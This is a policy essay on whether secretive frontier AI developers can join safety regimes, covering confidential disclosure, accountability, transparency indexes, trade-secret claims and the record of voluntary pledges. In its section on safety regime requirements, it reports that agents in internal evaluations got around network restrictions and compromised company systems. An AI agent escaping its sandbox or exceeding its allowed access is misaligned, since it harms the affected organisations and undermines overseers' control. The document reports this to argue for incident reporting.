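# Secretive AI companies in safety regimes: terms of entry, verification and sanctions

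## What limited transparency and accountability mean

A small number of companies train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and they hold most of the information about how they build those models, what the models can do and what went wrong in testing. Governments, researchers and the companies themselves have responded to the risks with safety regimes. A safety regime is a set of rules or pledges on AI safety, either voluntary or legally binding, together with any bodies that check and enforce them. Every regime depends on information from the companies, many of which publish little of it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores companies on how much they disclose.

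A company that publishes little has limited transparency. It may still be accountable, since it may give inspectors information that it withholds from the press. Publishing a great deal does not by itself make a company accountable.

### The companies and their models

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, which can write software, summarise contracts and answer medical questions. Training sets a model's parameters, or weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Sixteen companies signed a safety pledge at a summit in Seoul in 2024. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the text of the pledge in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents, loosely defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones.

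That is enough for a pledge, but a law needs a threshold that a court can apply. Legislators often base it on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the state's governor requested, call such thresholds imperfect but necessary, and mention the number of users as another possible measure. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, lists compute among the things it considers commercially sensitive. A company can therefore withhold from the public the figure that determines whether a law covers it.

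When a developer releases a new model, it usually publishes a system card, which is a report on the model's abilities, tests and safeguards. This is the main evidence most outsiders will ever get. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* describes two lapses from 2025. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, and Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published safety results. During those weeks, outsiders could not tell whether Google had done any safety testing.

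An open-weight model, such as DeepSeek's R1, is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Nobody can recall the downloaded copies if something goes wrong, whereas a developer that keeps its weights closed can withdraw its model, because customers reach it only through servers the developer controls. An open-weight developer can still be secretive. Outsiders can run their own tests on the model, but the files contain no training data, no results from the developer's tests and no record of incidents.

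### Three audiences for disclosure

Bommasani and colleagues divide transparency into what a company should disclose and to whom. The public can read only what the company publishes. A regulator is a government body that can legally demand information and often has a duty to keep it secret. An auditor is an outside organisation that uses non-public information to test the company's claims. Confidential disclosure means disclosure to a regulator or an auditor under a duty of secrecy.

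Suppose a developer tests whether a new model would help someone make a dangerous virus. It publishes only a one-sentence conclusion that the risk is acceptable, but it sends the regulator the full results, including the questions that the model answered too well. Publishing those questions might have helped someone make such a virus. The developer also lets an auditor rerun the tests and interview the staff who designed them. A journalist would rightly call this company closed, but the regulator and the auditor would have little to complain about.

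Something close to this happened in 2026, though with an auditor and no regulator. Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, extensive non-public data to judge how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the ground that it could speed up rival developers. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. Redactions mattered less in a pilot assessment earlier that year, which covered AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions.

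The Seoul pledge already separates public disclosure from disclosure to "trusted actors". Signatories promised public transparency except where it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. They should still share the details they withhold with trusted actors, including their home governments. The EU AI Act likewise pairs a public summary of training data with further disclosures to authorities.

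Companies give respectable reasons for preferring confidential disclosure. Anthropic, for example, argues that some safety information would be useful to malicious actors. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), which deals with models that companies use in-house, gives a less flattering reason. Developers may not want to reveal that their internal processes are inadequate, and a promise of confidentiality makes them less averse to scrutiny. This also supports confidentiality, because an auditor who learns about a bad process can press for a better one.

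The drawback is that everyone else has to trust the auditor. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on evaluators who work inside a developer, points out that if nothing about a review becomes public, outsiders can't assess its scope, quality or conclusions, and the developer feels no public pressure to deal with serious concerns. Bommasani and colleagues think policy should often prioritize the public, because citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to identify a technology's harms.

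Cotra (2026) goes further in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, arguing that opaque judgements by evaluators will not produce the standards that are missing. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control, and companies don't make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify. The objection seems right, but it applies more to some tasks than to others. An auditor can check in private whether a company ran a test it had promised to run, but a single auditor bound to secrecy is poorly placed to settle the scientific question of whether the test was any good.

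### Accountability as a relationship

Several writers on AI distinguish accountability from transparency using a definition from the study of government. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens (2007) found the word "accountability" too vague to settle whether the European Union had the accountability deficits that critics alleged, so he narrowed it to a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and then judges that conduct. The actor may then face consequences.

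The forum may be a court, a parliament, an audit office, a professional body or even a journalist, but it must be a specific person or body. Bovens therefore denies that transparency is enough for accountability, because putting a document on a website does not guarantee that any particular body will scrutinise it. The actor must also be obliged to give an account, so an actor that is free to give whatever account it likes is not accountable in this sense. The obligation can be informal or self-imposed, as with a voluntary audit.

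Scholars have disputed whether sanctions belong in the definition of accountability. Bovens includes the possibility of sanctions, and argues that it separates being held to account from a non-committal supply of information. He prefers the broader word "consequences", which covers fines, vetoes, calls for a minister's resignation and bad publicity. The forum need not impose them itself. Many audit offices, for example, can expose waste but leave it to parliament to order a stop to it.

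Bovens wrote about public institutions. *Accountability Capture* (2025) applies his model to organisations that run algorithmic systems, and *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on language models, adds the standards a forum judges by as a separate element. This addition matters for frontier AI because a forum judging whether a developer tested its model well enough often has no standard as definite as the speed limit a court applies to a speeding driver.

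When the actor is a secretive company, missing information first damages the explanation, because the company gives a thin account or none. It then affects questioning and judgement. A regulator who has never heard of a failed test will not ask about it, and any judgement rests on evidence that the company selected. The regulator may keep its formal power to impose consequences but have no findings that would trigger its use. The company is still obliged to explain itself, though, and where a rule makes the explanation compulsory, silence is a breach that a forum can see without inside knowledge.

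Customers may be able to serve as the forum when a product disappoints them, but not when it harms other people. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) discusses a proposal of this sort by Hoffman and Beato, who favour "permissionless innovation". Customers would presumably punish a developer that performs badly, or explains too little about its AI, by taking their business elsewhere. But a buyer whom a model helps to break into someone else's computers has no such reason to leave, and the victim, who is not a customer, cannot punish the developer this way.

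An accountability relationship can also fail when the forum has plenty of information but no consequence follows. In May 2026 METR reviewed what Anthropic had written about automated research in a risk report and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other faults, METR thought that a survey on model use provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. A forum had therefore received an account, examined it and judged it negatively. But according to *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), outsiders at AI laboratories can usually ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything. The paper argues that a record of decisions provides only answerability if it cannot lead to correction, remedy or sanction. Bovens is more lenient, since he would count the bad publicity as a consequence. Much of the disagreement about whether AI companies are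 accountable today is about how far publicity should count.

### What safety regimes require, and the forms they take

Regimes usually ask a frontier developer for some mix of a safety framework, testing before release, and security for the model's weights. A safety framework sets out which severe risks the company tests for and what it will do at set danger levels. The Seoul signatories promised to publish one, to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds. Testing before release sometimes involves outside evaluators or governments. The weights need security because a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

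The Seoul text contains no duty to report critical incidents, such as a model escaping its test environment, but later events have shown the need for one. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity evaluations got around network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of both OpenAI and Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI's engineers had seen some unauthorised traffic in May but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July. A duty to report incidents would therefore do little unless companies also monitored their systems well enough to notice them.

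These requirements reach companies through four main types of regime:

- In a pledge, companies publicly promise to behave in certain ways, and no law compels them to.
- A statute imposes duties and gives a public authority the power to enforce them, as California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act do.
- Under an audit scheme, outside bodies test a developer's claims, in the words of *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), with "deep, secure access to non-public information".
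- In an international agreement, states accept obligations towards one another and may let one another check, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1987 when they admitted each other's inspectors to their missile sites.

Real arrangements mix the types. In September 2026 President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on "Super Intelligence" at the White House, a pledge that includes an audit scheme. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary deal on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) says that it creates no legally binding rules, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of its terms as "police yourselves". Anthropic nonetheless cited the accord two weeks after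 the signing, when it announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access.

### A minimum condition for taking part

Whether a secretive company can take part in a safety regime depends on what taking part requires. A workable minimum is that some body outside the company must be able to learn whether the company keeps its obligations and act on the answer. No experiment or case study establishes this working standard, and other standards are defensible.

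The condition does not mention the public, so a company that publishes almost nothing could satisfy it. Learning requires verification, which means checking the company's statements against evidence it does not fully control. Acting means bringing about a consequence that the company cannot block, such as a fine, an order to withdraw a model or just a damaging public finding. One body can learn and another can act, as with Bovens's audit offices and parliaments, provided that the first tells the second what it found.

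Two of METR's reviews show how the condition works. For the first, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could veto publication or redact any part of the review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. The arrangement still fails the condition, because Anthropic could have blocked an unwelcome review.

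The terms had improved by November. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but also judged it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This arrangement comes closer, though METR could act only by publishing, and it had access because Anthropic chose to grant it.

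Rosenbacke and colleagues would probably find the condition too weak, since they ultimately want an outside supervisor with authority to stop a company. A weaker condition is more practical, though, because if outsiders at most laboratories have no such authority, nearly every current arrangement would fail a standard that required it, and the standard would not help distinguish better arrangements from worse ones.

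The condition does require obligations specific enough to check. An outsider can find out whether a company ran a particular test before release, but not whether it "acted responsibly" unless someone defines that phrase. The Seoul text partly meets this requirement. It states that it should be possible to assess whether a company has breached its thresholds, but it lets each company set its own.

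## Establishing what a company withholds and why

A body checking whether a company meets its obligations first has to find out what the company publishes and what it withholds. Two indexes, one from university researchers and one from an advocacy group, try to measure this for the leading developers, and they show fairly clearly where the gaps are. The reasons for the gaps are harder to establish, but they matter because a company protecting a valuable dataset might accept a confidential inspection that a company hiding something embarrassing would refuse.

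### Counting what companies publish

For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, a team from Stanford and other universities scored companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, giving one point for each indicator that a company's public disclosures satisfied. Thirty-four indicators cover the resources that go into a model, such as training data and compute; 30 cover the model itself, including its risks; and 36 cover its distribution and use. The team made several indicators stricter than in earlier editions. For example, a company used to earn a point for any clear description of what its model could do, even one as broad as "text generation", but now it has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for.

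The team asked 23 companies to each write a report covering all the indicators. Seven did so: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer. The team then compiled reports from public material for six others it considered too significant to leave out: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined. One company that declined said it did not consider itself an AI developer, and another said its staff were too busy.

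Two researchers scored each answer independently and agreed 89% of the time. They sent every company its provisional score and let it respond, which raised scores by almost ten points on average.

IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's three years, and xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26, although both publish their models' weights. The mean score was just under 41, down from 58 in 2024.

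That fall overstates the change, because 55 of the 100 indicators were new in 2025, only nine stayed exactly the same, and the newly added companies all scored badly. The published scores of the nine companies that appear in both years fell by only about five or six points on average. Among them, IBM rose from 64 to 95 and Writer from 56 to 72, while OpenAI fell from 49 to 35, Meta from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18. Some of the losses are clear regardless of the new indicators. For example, AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data as 1.2 trillion tokens (fragments of text) in 2024 but gave no figure in 2025.

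Scores also depend on whether a company cooperated. Reports that the researchers compiled scored about half as high as those the companies wrote. Some indicators cover information that few companies would publish unless asked, such as an organisation chart of the teams that build the model, so a low score partly measures reluctance to fill in a university's questionnaire. But it also reflects less public disclosure. On six items that anyone can check, such as whether the weights and the terms of use are public, companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 points and the rest averaged 3.5.

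Stanford HAI's summary, *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), names four topics on which the whole industry is opaque: training data, training compute, how people use the models, and the resulting effects on society. Companies earned 15% of the available points for disclosing basic properties of their training data, such as its size and languages. Ten of the 13 companies disclosed nothing about the energy use, carbon emissions or water use involved in building their models. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to measure its model's abilities, so outsiders can't tell how much of a high score is due to the model having been trained on the test questions.

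Two of the gaps matter directly for safety regimes. Only IBM and Writer disclosed how much compute they used in the final training run. The companies that disclose least about compute own the models that outsiders believe used the most, which are the models that legal compute thresholds are meant to cover. Only four companies (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) both tested their models for risks before release and published the results at release.

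Stanford CRFM, which runs the index, still lists these December 2025 scores as current on its results page, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

### Grading safety practice

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses more broadly how responsibly companies develop and deploy their systems. The institute is a nonprofit focused on large-scale risks from technology. For the July 2026 edition, its staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, organized it under 37 indicators in six domains, and sent the companies a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the domains they knew, without fixed weights for the indicators. The institute averaged the grades on a scale where an A is worth 4, and Anthropic scored highest with 2.66, a C+.

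Eight companies appear in both indexes.

| Company | *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, score out of 100 | Who wrote that report | Future of Life Institute grade, July 2026 | Answered the institute's survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | Researchers | C+ | Yes |
| Google | 41 | Company | C | Yes |
| OpenAI | 35 | Company | C | Yes |
| DeepSeek | 32 | Researchers | F | No |
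| Meta | 31 | Company | D+ | Yes |
| Alibaba | 26 | Researchers | D- | No |
| Mistral | 18 | Researchers | F | No |
| xAI | 14 | Researchers | F | No |

OpenAI and DeepSeek are only three points apart in the first column but far apart in the grades, because they withhold different things. On compute, DeepSeek earned 44% of the points and OpenAI none, while on risks DeepSeek earned 20% and OpenAI 60%. A regulator interested in dangerous capabilities would learn little from the two totals and more from the scores by topic.

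Both indexes have limits. The academic one counts only public disclosure, so it misses whatever a company tells a regulator in confidence. The researchers concede that Chinese companies may have other channels for working with their government. A point also records only that a company disclosed something, so a developer can earn one for publishing risk thresholds that are recklessly high.

The Future of Life Institute's graders do judge quality, but mostly from the same public material. The institute says it cannot verify what companies tell it and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also has difficulty distinguishing poor transparency from poor practice. For example, its index found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI, which could mean that xAI has no such team or that it does not describe the one it has. xAI's overall grade fell from D to F in the same edition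 in which it stopped answering the survey, and some of that fall may reflect missing evidence rather than worse conduct. Answering does not guarantee a good grade, however. The Chinese developer Z.ai answered and scored 0.88, only 0.01 more than Alibaba, which did not answer.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk, and that several of its graders share its concerns. The choice of indicators reflects this. The "information sharing" domain gives credit for endorsing a 2025 statement that called for a prohibition on superintelligence, a policy position that tells the public nothing about how a company works. For learning only what a company withholds, the academic index is more useful despite its age, and the newer one is useful mainly for its record of who answered which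 questions.

### Trade secrets and security

When companies explain why they withhold information, they most often cite competition. Anthropic gave researchers the same sentence for 27 of the 100 indicators, saying that the information was proprietary and that secrecy protected its competitive advantage. This reason is hard to test because it can be given for anything from data to staffing.

xAI has had to defend a trade-secret claim in court. A California law, AB 2013, has since January 2026 required developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data, covering 12 topics such as the sources of the data and whether the developer licensed it. xAI sued in December 2025. Its complaint, which Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes, describes training datasets as "valuable precisely because they are not public".

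In March 2026 a federal judge, Jesus Bernal, refused to suspend California's training data disclosure law while xAI's challenge proceeded. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, he accepted that datasets could in principle be trade secrets, but found that xAI had not described its own specifically enough to distinguish them from general knowledge in the field. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes him as seeing "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" for the company, but an injunction requires a likelihood of success.

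xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard argument on 18 November. The court had published no decision ten days later, as Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports. xAI argues there that even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals what data to collect, and California replies that a high-level summary exposes no specific secret. Meanwhile the duty applies, and xAI has posted a summary that names broad groups of sources, much as OpenAI's does.

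The judge's demand for particularity is also a good test outside court. A company with a real trade secret should be able to tell someone, in confidence, what the secret is and how a rival would use it. It should also withhold roughly only what has commercial value, and a rival gains very little from learning that a competitor tested its model for help with bioweapons. xAI withheld more than that in 2025, when it earned no points for disclosing risks or the measures it took against them. It has since published and updated a safety framework, so it is no longer completely silent on risk.

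Google justifies its secrecy partly on security grounds, and its explanations are more specific than Anthropic's. It told the researchers that details of its training data could help someone poison the data by planting material in the sources so that the model learns something harmful. It also argued that compute figures, combined with the number of parameters and a description of the data, could help outsiders reverse-engineer its models. A technical expert could assess each claim separately, and might accept the first but doubt the second.

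One way to test a company's security reason for withholding information is to ask whether a less detailed answer would be harmless and, if so, whether the company gives one. Eight of the 13 companies, including Google and Anthropic, described how they protect their model weights from theft, at a level of detail that the researchers think reduces security little, if at all. A company that can safely describe these defences can probably give a rough description of most other things. The exceptions would be details that are dangerous in themselves, such as some test questions.

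### State secrecy and companies without a product

Governments may forbid some companies from disclosing information. This could explain why DeepSeek has published no safety framework and did not answer the institute's survey. China's Data Security Law of 2021 bars companies from giving data stored in the country to foreign courts or law-enforcement bodies without official approval, and Chinese law also protects state secrets. These rules could well apply if a foreign regulator demanded DeepSeek's internal records.

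Chinese law explains much less about why DeepSeek did not answer a voluntary questionnaire, since Z.ai works under the same law and answered it. DeepSeek itself discloses how long its final training run took and what hardware it used, which is more than OpenAI or Anthropic discloses about compute. But none of the three Chinese companies in the Future of Life Institute index has published a full safety framework, so a common cause seems likely, perhaps that their own government expects something different from them. A company that gives the law as its reason for withholding information should be able to cite the provision and show that domestic competitors withhold the same things. It should also be willing to say whether its own government has the information. DeepSeek has released a newer model, V4, since the institute chose which companies to grade, which gives researchers another chance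 to make these comparisons.

American developers also face secrecy rules when they do classified work. In June 2025, Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for US agencies that operate in classified settings. AB 2013 exempts national-security and defence systems that a developer makes available only to a federal entity, so California does not require even a summary for them. Sometimes the developer itself does not have the information. The Future of Life Institute recounts that when interviewers pressed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the company's possible role in a military strike, he conceded that he did not know how the system had been used.

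If a company says a government restriction prevents disclosure, the government can settle the claim by confirming that the restriction exists without revealing what it covers. The restriction should also be narrow. Classifying one deployment of a model does not justify withholding safety tests on its commercial version.

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence with two colleagues in 2024. They announced that its first product would be a safe superintelligence and that the company would do nothing else until then. Under that plan, the company has no release to write a system card for. Neither index covers it, because the academic one excludes developers that released no model during the year and the institute concentrates on companies that have deployed highly capable models. AB 2013 would not apply to it before a release either, since the duty begins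 when a developer makes a system publicly available to Californians.

Outsiders can easily confirm that a company has no product, but that explains only its silence about products. A company can train a dangerous model and use it in-house for months without releasing it, so the lack of a product would not explain a refusal to say what it is training, how it secures the weights or who inside has access.

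### Unwillingness

No company gives unwillingness as its reason for withholding information, so outsiders have to infer it, mostly by ruling out other reasons. This is often easier with information that the company used to publish. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. Meta listed the kinds of behaviour it prohibited in Llama 2, such as help with terrorism or hateful content, but published no similar list for Llama 4, and no technical report either. It is hard to see how such a list would help a rival or an attacker. OpenAI has a somewhat better excuse, since a newer model might involve a supplier that wanted to stay anonymous.

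A company that is unwilling to disclose information has not necessarily behaved badly. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* suggests that copyright suits discourage companies from describing their training data, and that publishing a model's risks could invite claims from people it harms. The fear of lawsuits is reasonable, since Anthropic settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion. The public has reasons to respect trade secrets and security, but no obvious reason to respect a company's private interest in staying silent to avoid lawsuits, however strong that interest may be.

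Mistral is the hardest of these companies to classify. It earned no points in 2025 for disclosure about the resources behind its model, and it ignored the institute's survey a year later. Mistral told Axios that the institute's approach penalises open models, whose users can add the safety controls that their setting requires. That might explain why a model lacks a safeguard, but not why Mistral didn't describe the resources behind it. The argument also doesn't fit the model that the academic index scored, Mistral Medium 3, which was closed-weight.

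Offering a company confidentiality is a better way to tell these reasons apart than reading its explanations. Trade-secret and security objections should mostly disappear if the recipient must keep the answer secret and store it safely. A legal prohibition would still apply, and the company could cite it. If a company can't cite such a law and still refuses to answer a short list of questions from a trustworthy body bound to secrecy, the most likely remaining explanation is that it doesn't want to answer.

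### What silence ought to reveal

According to an argument in economics, none of this investigation should be necessary, because a company's silence reveals what it is hiding. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version in 1981. They assume that a seller knows the quality of its product and buyers do not. The seller can prove the quality or stay silent, but it cannot lie, and buyers pay what they expect the product to be worth.

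Suppose that firms' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100. If buyers treat a silent firm as average, they pay it 50, so every firm above 50 gains by disclosing its quality. Buyers then realise that the firms still silent average 25 and pay them that, so the firms between 25 and 50 disclose too. The average of the rest falls to 12.5, the firms above 12.5 disclose, and so on until only a firm of quality zero has nothing to gain by disclosing. Economists call this unravelling. In a market that worked this way, nobody would need to compel disclosure.

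Later economists, among them Boyan Jovanovic and Robert Verrecchia, added a cost of disclosure. Suppose the cost is 10, and let *t* be the quality at which a firm is indifferent between disclosing and staying silent. All firms below *t* stay silent, so buyers pay a silent firm the average of that group, *t*/2. A firm of quality *t* earns *t* − 10 by disclosing, so *t* − 10 = *t*/2 and *t* = 20. A firm of quality 30 discloses and keeps 20, more than the 10 it would get by staying silent. A firm of quality 15 would keep only 5 if it disclosed, so it stays silent.

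The threshold for disclosure is always twice the cost of disclosing. At a cost of 10, every silent firm is in the worst fifth, so silence is still a bad sign. At a cost of 50 or more, even the best firm gains nothing by disclosing, so silence carries no information.

For AI developers the costs of disclosure are probably high and certainly unequal. Suppose that half the firms face a cost of 10 and the other half, which have more valuable secrets, face a cost of 40, regardless of their quality. By the same reasoning, the average quality of silent firms is now about 29. Firms with valuable secrets stay silent up to a quality of about 69, so some silent firms are quite good. Their legitimate secrecy also makes it easier for firms with little to protect to stay silent. Those firms used to disclose from 20 upwards but now stay silent up to about 39, because buyers can no longer tell them from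 firms with a good reason for silence.

The model also assumes that buyers care about the quality in question. Many customers of an AI company want a capable and cheap AI model, while the harm from a dangerous one may fall on strangers. The academic index shows something like the predicted effect where buyers do want assurance. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses scored more than twice as high on average as the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers. A business that builds a product on someone else's AI model takes on some of its risks and has reason to ask about them. But Amazon, one of the four, scored only 39.

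The large developers Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, are clustered in the middle of the ranking, with scores from 31 to 46. The researchers suggest that such companies want to avoid a very low score but see little benefit in a very high one. The companies' disclosure has not unravelled as it would in Grossman and Milgrom's market, where the best of the five would have kept disclosing to distinguish itself from the others.

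Two more of the model's assumptions fail for safety in particular. In the model, buyers can check what a firm discloses, but the Future of Life Institute had to take companies at their word. When nobody can check, a careful developer gains little by describing its precautions, because a careless one can write the same description. The firm in the model also knows its own quality. An AI developer may not have run the relevant test, or may not know what the result means, and then its silence reflects ignorance rather than bad news.

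A regime can change some of these conditions. If answering a regulator in confidence costs a company 2 and publishing the same information would cost it 10, the threshold in the simple model drops from 20 to 4, provided that the regulator can check the answers and companies gain something by giving good ones. A refusal to answer would then be much stronger evidence of a problem than an omission from a public report.

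## Deciding whether to admit a company, and what pledges have achieved

In a voluntary regime, no one can question a company, even in confidence, until it joins, and someone must decide how much it has to disclose before joining. One policy is to admit a secretive company on easy terms and tighten them later. The other is to keep it out until it has disclosed something useful. The choice matters a great deal for pledges and audit schemes, but it hardly arises under a statute, which covers every company above its threshold.

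### Easy entry or disclosure first

There are three main arguments for easy entry. A company that joins usually has to name people who will attend meetings and answer letters, so officials know whom to call when one of its models gets out of a test environment. Joining also commits the company to promises that outsiders can judge it by. Finally, strict terms tend to exclude the companies that outsiders know least about, which makes it harder for the regime to address its main difficulty, missing information.

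Members can also agree to stricter terms after joining. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer committed states to little more than research and sharing information. Two years later, the Montreal Protocol committed its members to cut production of ozone-depleting chemicals and restricted trade in them with states that stayed out. The example is slightly weaker evidence for easy entry than it seems, because scientists had reported the Antarctic ozone hole between the two agreements and the trade restrictions made staying out expensive.

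The main objection is that membership gives a company credit whether or not it changes anything. In the late 1980s the American chemical industry's trade association started Responsible Care, a programme whose members promised to improve their safety and environmental performance. Members could advertise their membership, but for years the programme had no outside checks or real penalties. Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with other chemical firms and found that the members' environmental performance was improving more slowly.

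Lax members can also weaken the rules for everyone else, because members of a voluntary body usually write its next rules together. *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1998) models this problem for treaties. In the model, a group that starts with the states most willing to accept demanding terms and admits others later cooperates more deeply than one that admits everyone at the start.

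Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's better-known paper, *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), gives a reason to distrust compliance, the usual measure of success. It argues that states may keep most of their treaties because the treaties require little that they would not have done anyway. Other scholars had inferred from the high rate of compliance that treaties need little enforcement. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom define the depth of an agreement as how far it makes its members depart from what they would otherwise have done. Deep agreements need stronger penalties, because members have more to gain by cheating.

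A compliance rate means little unless one knows what the signatories were doing before they signed. If ten companies promise to publish a page about safety and all ten already have one, compliance is 100% but nothing has changed. Ten other companies might promise to let an outsider test every new model before release, when only two of them already do this. If six do it a year later, compliance is only 60%, but four companies have changed their behaviour.

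Much of the disagreement about entry terms is about how much membership is worth to a company. If it brings customers, official goodwill or protection from stricter rules, a regime can require disclosure in exchange for membership, but it loses that leverage if it admits everyone. If membership is worth little, strict terms will keep secretive companies out. Almost all the evidence on AI comes from pledges with easy terms, so it shows much more about the effects of easy terms than of strict ones.

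### The Seoul safety frameworks

The Seoul pledge of May 2024 is the best test so far because one of its promises had a deadline. The 16 original signatories and four companies that joined later promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of these documents, showed in December 2025 that 12 of the 20 had published one: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, NAVER, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. IBM had summarised its existing practices without producing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The other six had not published a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Zhipu AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi.

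Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks when they signed, although Google DeepMind's was only days old and may have been written with the summit in mind. That leaves about nine companies that the pledge could have led to adopt one. The timing suggests that it did so for several of them. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta and Microsoft all published frameworks in the first two weeks of February 2025, just before or during the Paris summit. Some of them might have written one eventually, but it is hard to explain five in two weeks without the deadline.

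xAI, which later tied for last place in the 2025 transparency index, published a draft that same month. It promised a final version within three months, missed that date and published it in August. So a company that discloses very little can still produce a document when it has a date to meet and its competitors are meeting it. How closely xAI follows the document is another matter, and the pledge gave nobody the job of finding out.

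At least one of the six has made little progress since. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no full framework when the Future of Life Institute graded it in July 2026. Mistral's position is less clear. In 2025 it signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires developers of the most capable models to give the EU's AI Office a framework but doesn't require them to publish all of it. Mistral could therefore satisfy the regulator and still appear to be behind on a public list.

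None of the six suffered any formal consequence for missing the deadline. The pledge has no procedure for removing a signatory, and METR keeps its list on its own initiative.

### The 2023 White House pledges

An earlier pledge contained more promises but no comparable deadline. In July 2023 seven companies made eight commitments to the Biden administration, covering areas such as testing, security and research into harms to society. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The White House's announcement of the second round, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), presented the commitments as immediate steps while the administration worked on regulation.

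*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each copied from the text, and scores all 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024. The mean score was 52%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff.

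Companies did worst on security for model weights, with a mean of 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, including Meta, Nvidia and IBM. The researchers looked for cybersecurity practices for the weights, a programme for detecting insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights. The mean implies that the other five companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) together earned only about eight of their 15 possible points.

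Wang and colleagues gave a zero whenever they found no adequate public evidence, so the 11 companies that scored zero may still protect their weights. The companies' only promise to publish evidence was in the commitment on public reporting. Some signatories hardly develop models, so the commitment to protect weights suited them badly. But most of the developers in the 2025 transparency index described how they protect their weights, so security is a weak reason for disclosing nothing.

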